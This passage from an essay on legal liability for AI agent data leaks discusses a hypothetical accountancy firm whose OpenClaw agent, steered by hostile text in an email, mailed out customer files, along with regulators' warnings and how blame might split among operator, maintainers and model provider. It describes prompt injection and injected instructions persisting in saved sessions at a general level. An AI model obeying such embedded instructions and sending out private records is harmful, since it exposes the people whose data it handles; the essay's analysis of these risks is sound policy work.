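Those terms do not bind the firm's customers, who could still try to sue the provider. They might argue that the provider sold the model for use in agents while knowing that hostile text could control the model. The provider would answer that the firm chose to give the model both customer files and an outgoing mail account. It is legally unclear whether a provider's security duties cover how easily its model can be tricked. The firm's liability is much clearer, since the danger is well known and the firm could have required approval for every attachment.

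All this assumes the firm can find the cause. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that hostile text can remain in a saved session and affect what the agent does later, for another user or on another messaging service. The email that caused the leak might have arrived weeks earlier. Without usable logs, the firm may be unable to prove that its own precautions were adequate or that somebody else was at fault.

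### What authorities have done

On February 12, 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority issued a warning about open source AI agents. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* reports that the authority cited the risk of data breaches, account takeovers and remote access to people's computers. The authority told users and companies to keep such agents off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026).

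The regulator that would investigate the leak had already advised against what the accountancy firm did, so the firm could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the danger. The advice was aimed at people who use agents, whom the GDPR also allows the regulator to hold responsible. A later Dutch parliamentary document, available through the service 1848, repeats the concern and adds that AI assistants make it less clear who is responsible for their actions.

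China went further in March by restricting the use of OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Its national cybersecurity response centre, CNCERT, also published an alert. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), the alert said that weak default settings combined with extensive permissions could expose business data and passwords in sectors such as finance and energy. At the same time, some local governments were promoting businesses based on OpenClaw. The restrictions reduce the risk to state bodies and banks, but small private firms get little more than a warning.

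Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a statement on the risks of OpenClaw and similar agents, according to CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*. According to Zheng and colleagues, joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and agencies in other countries lists autonomous agent frameworks among the critical routes of attack for 2026.

Such guidance can affect a later lawsuit, though it does not usually create new legal duties. Courts and regulators judge precautions partly by what was known at the time. An operator who gave an agent access to customer records in December 2025 could more easily claim ignorance than one who did so a year later. The same applies to maintainers and providers, who also read these warnings.

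### Where responsibility should lie

The case for blaming the operator is that the firm chose to connect the agent to its customers' records. The firm got cheaper office work, while the customers took on a risk without being asked. The firm could have used a copy of the data without bank details, or an agent that drafted emails for an employee to send. No other party knew which files were on the computer.

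This argument depends on the firm having understood its choice. Zheng and colleagues argue that a growing share of OpenClaw's users have no technical background and cannot understand most security research. They also argue that OpenClaw's protections do not match the power it gives an agent. An OpenClaw maintainer warned in January that people who cannot use a command line should stay away from it, but version 2.0 made installation easier for them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for an accountant, who could have asked an expert before exposing other people's data, though it is a reasonable one for a hobbyist who loses their own files.

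Maintainers have more influence than any single operator because one change to a default reaches every new installation. They also know which protections their defaults leave off, while the firm would have to find out. Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, often argue that whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. When the accident results from a missing sandbox, that is arguably the maintainers.

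They can answer that they gave the software away, published its limits and never agreed to cover strangers' losses. If volunteers could lose their homes over a bug in free code, fewer people would publish any, and companies could take over the work. This is a good reason to protect Aider's volunteers or a student who shares a skill. It is less convincing for a foundation that has paid staff and corporate donors and is now trying to attract companies. The Cyber Resilience Act reflects this difference by creating a category of stewards, but it requires them to have a security policy and does not require safe defaults.

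Providers earn money from every request, including the one that sent the spreadsheet. They also know best how easily their models follow injected instructions, and they can afford to compensate victims. A provider could, in principle, refuse service to harnesses that run commands without checks, much as Anthropic blocked the use of its subscriptions in other companies' harnesses.

But a provider cannot see most of a harness's protections, so it would have to rely on what the maintainers told it or inspect customers' machines. It would also be judging its own competitors, so people would suspect a commercial motive behind a safety ban, as they did with Anthropic's subscription rules. Making providers liable for every leak could also push them to monitor customers' prompts more closely, which would reduce the privacy that the rule was meant to protect.

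Dividing responsibility by what each party controls would be fairer. The firm should answer for which records the agent could reach, a well-funded foundation for defaults it knows to be unsafe, and the provider for how well its model resists hostile text and how honestly it describes the remaining risk. Current law follows this only in part. It gives customers in the EU one party they can identify and hold to account, so they avoid being caught in a dispute between companies they don't know. But that party is often the smallest, and a four-person firm may be unable to pay 600 claims.
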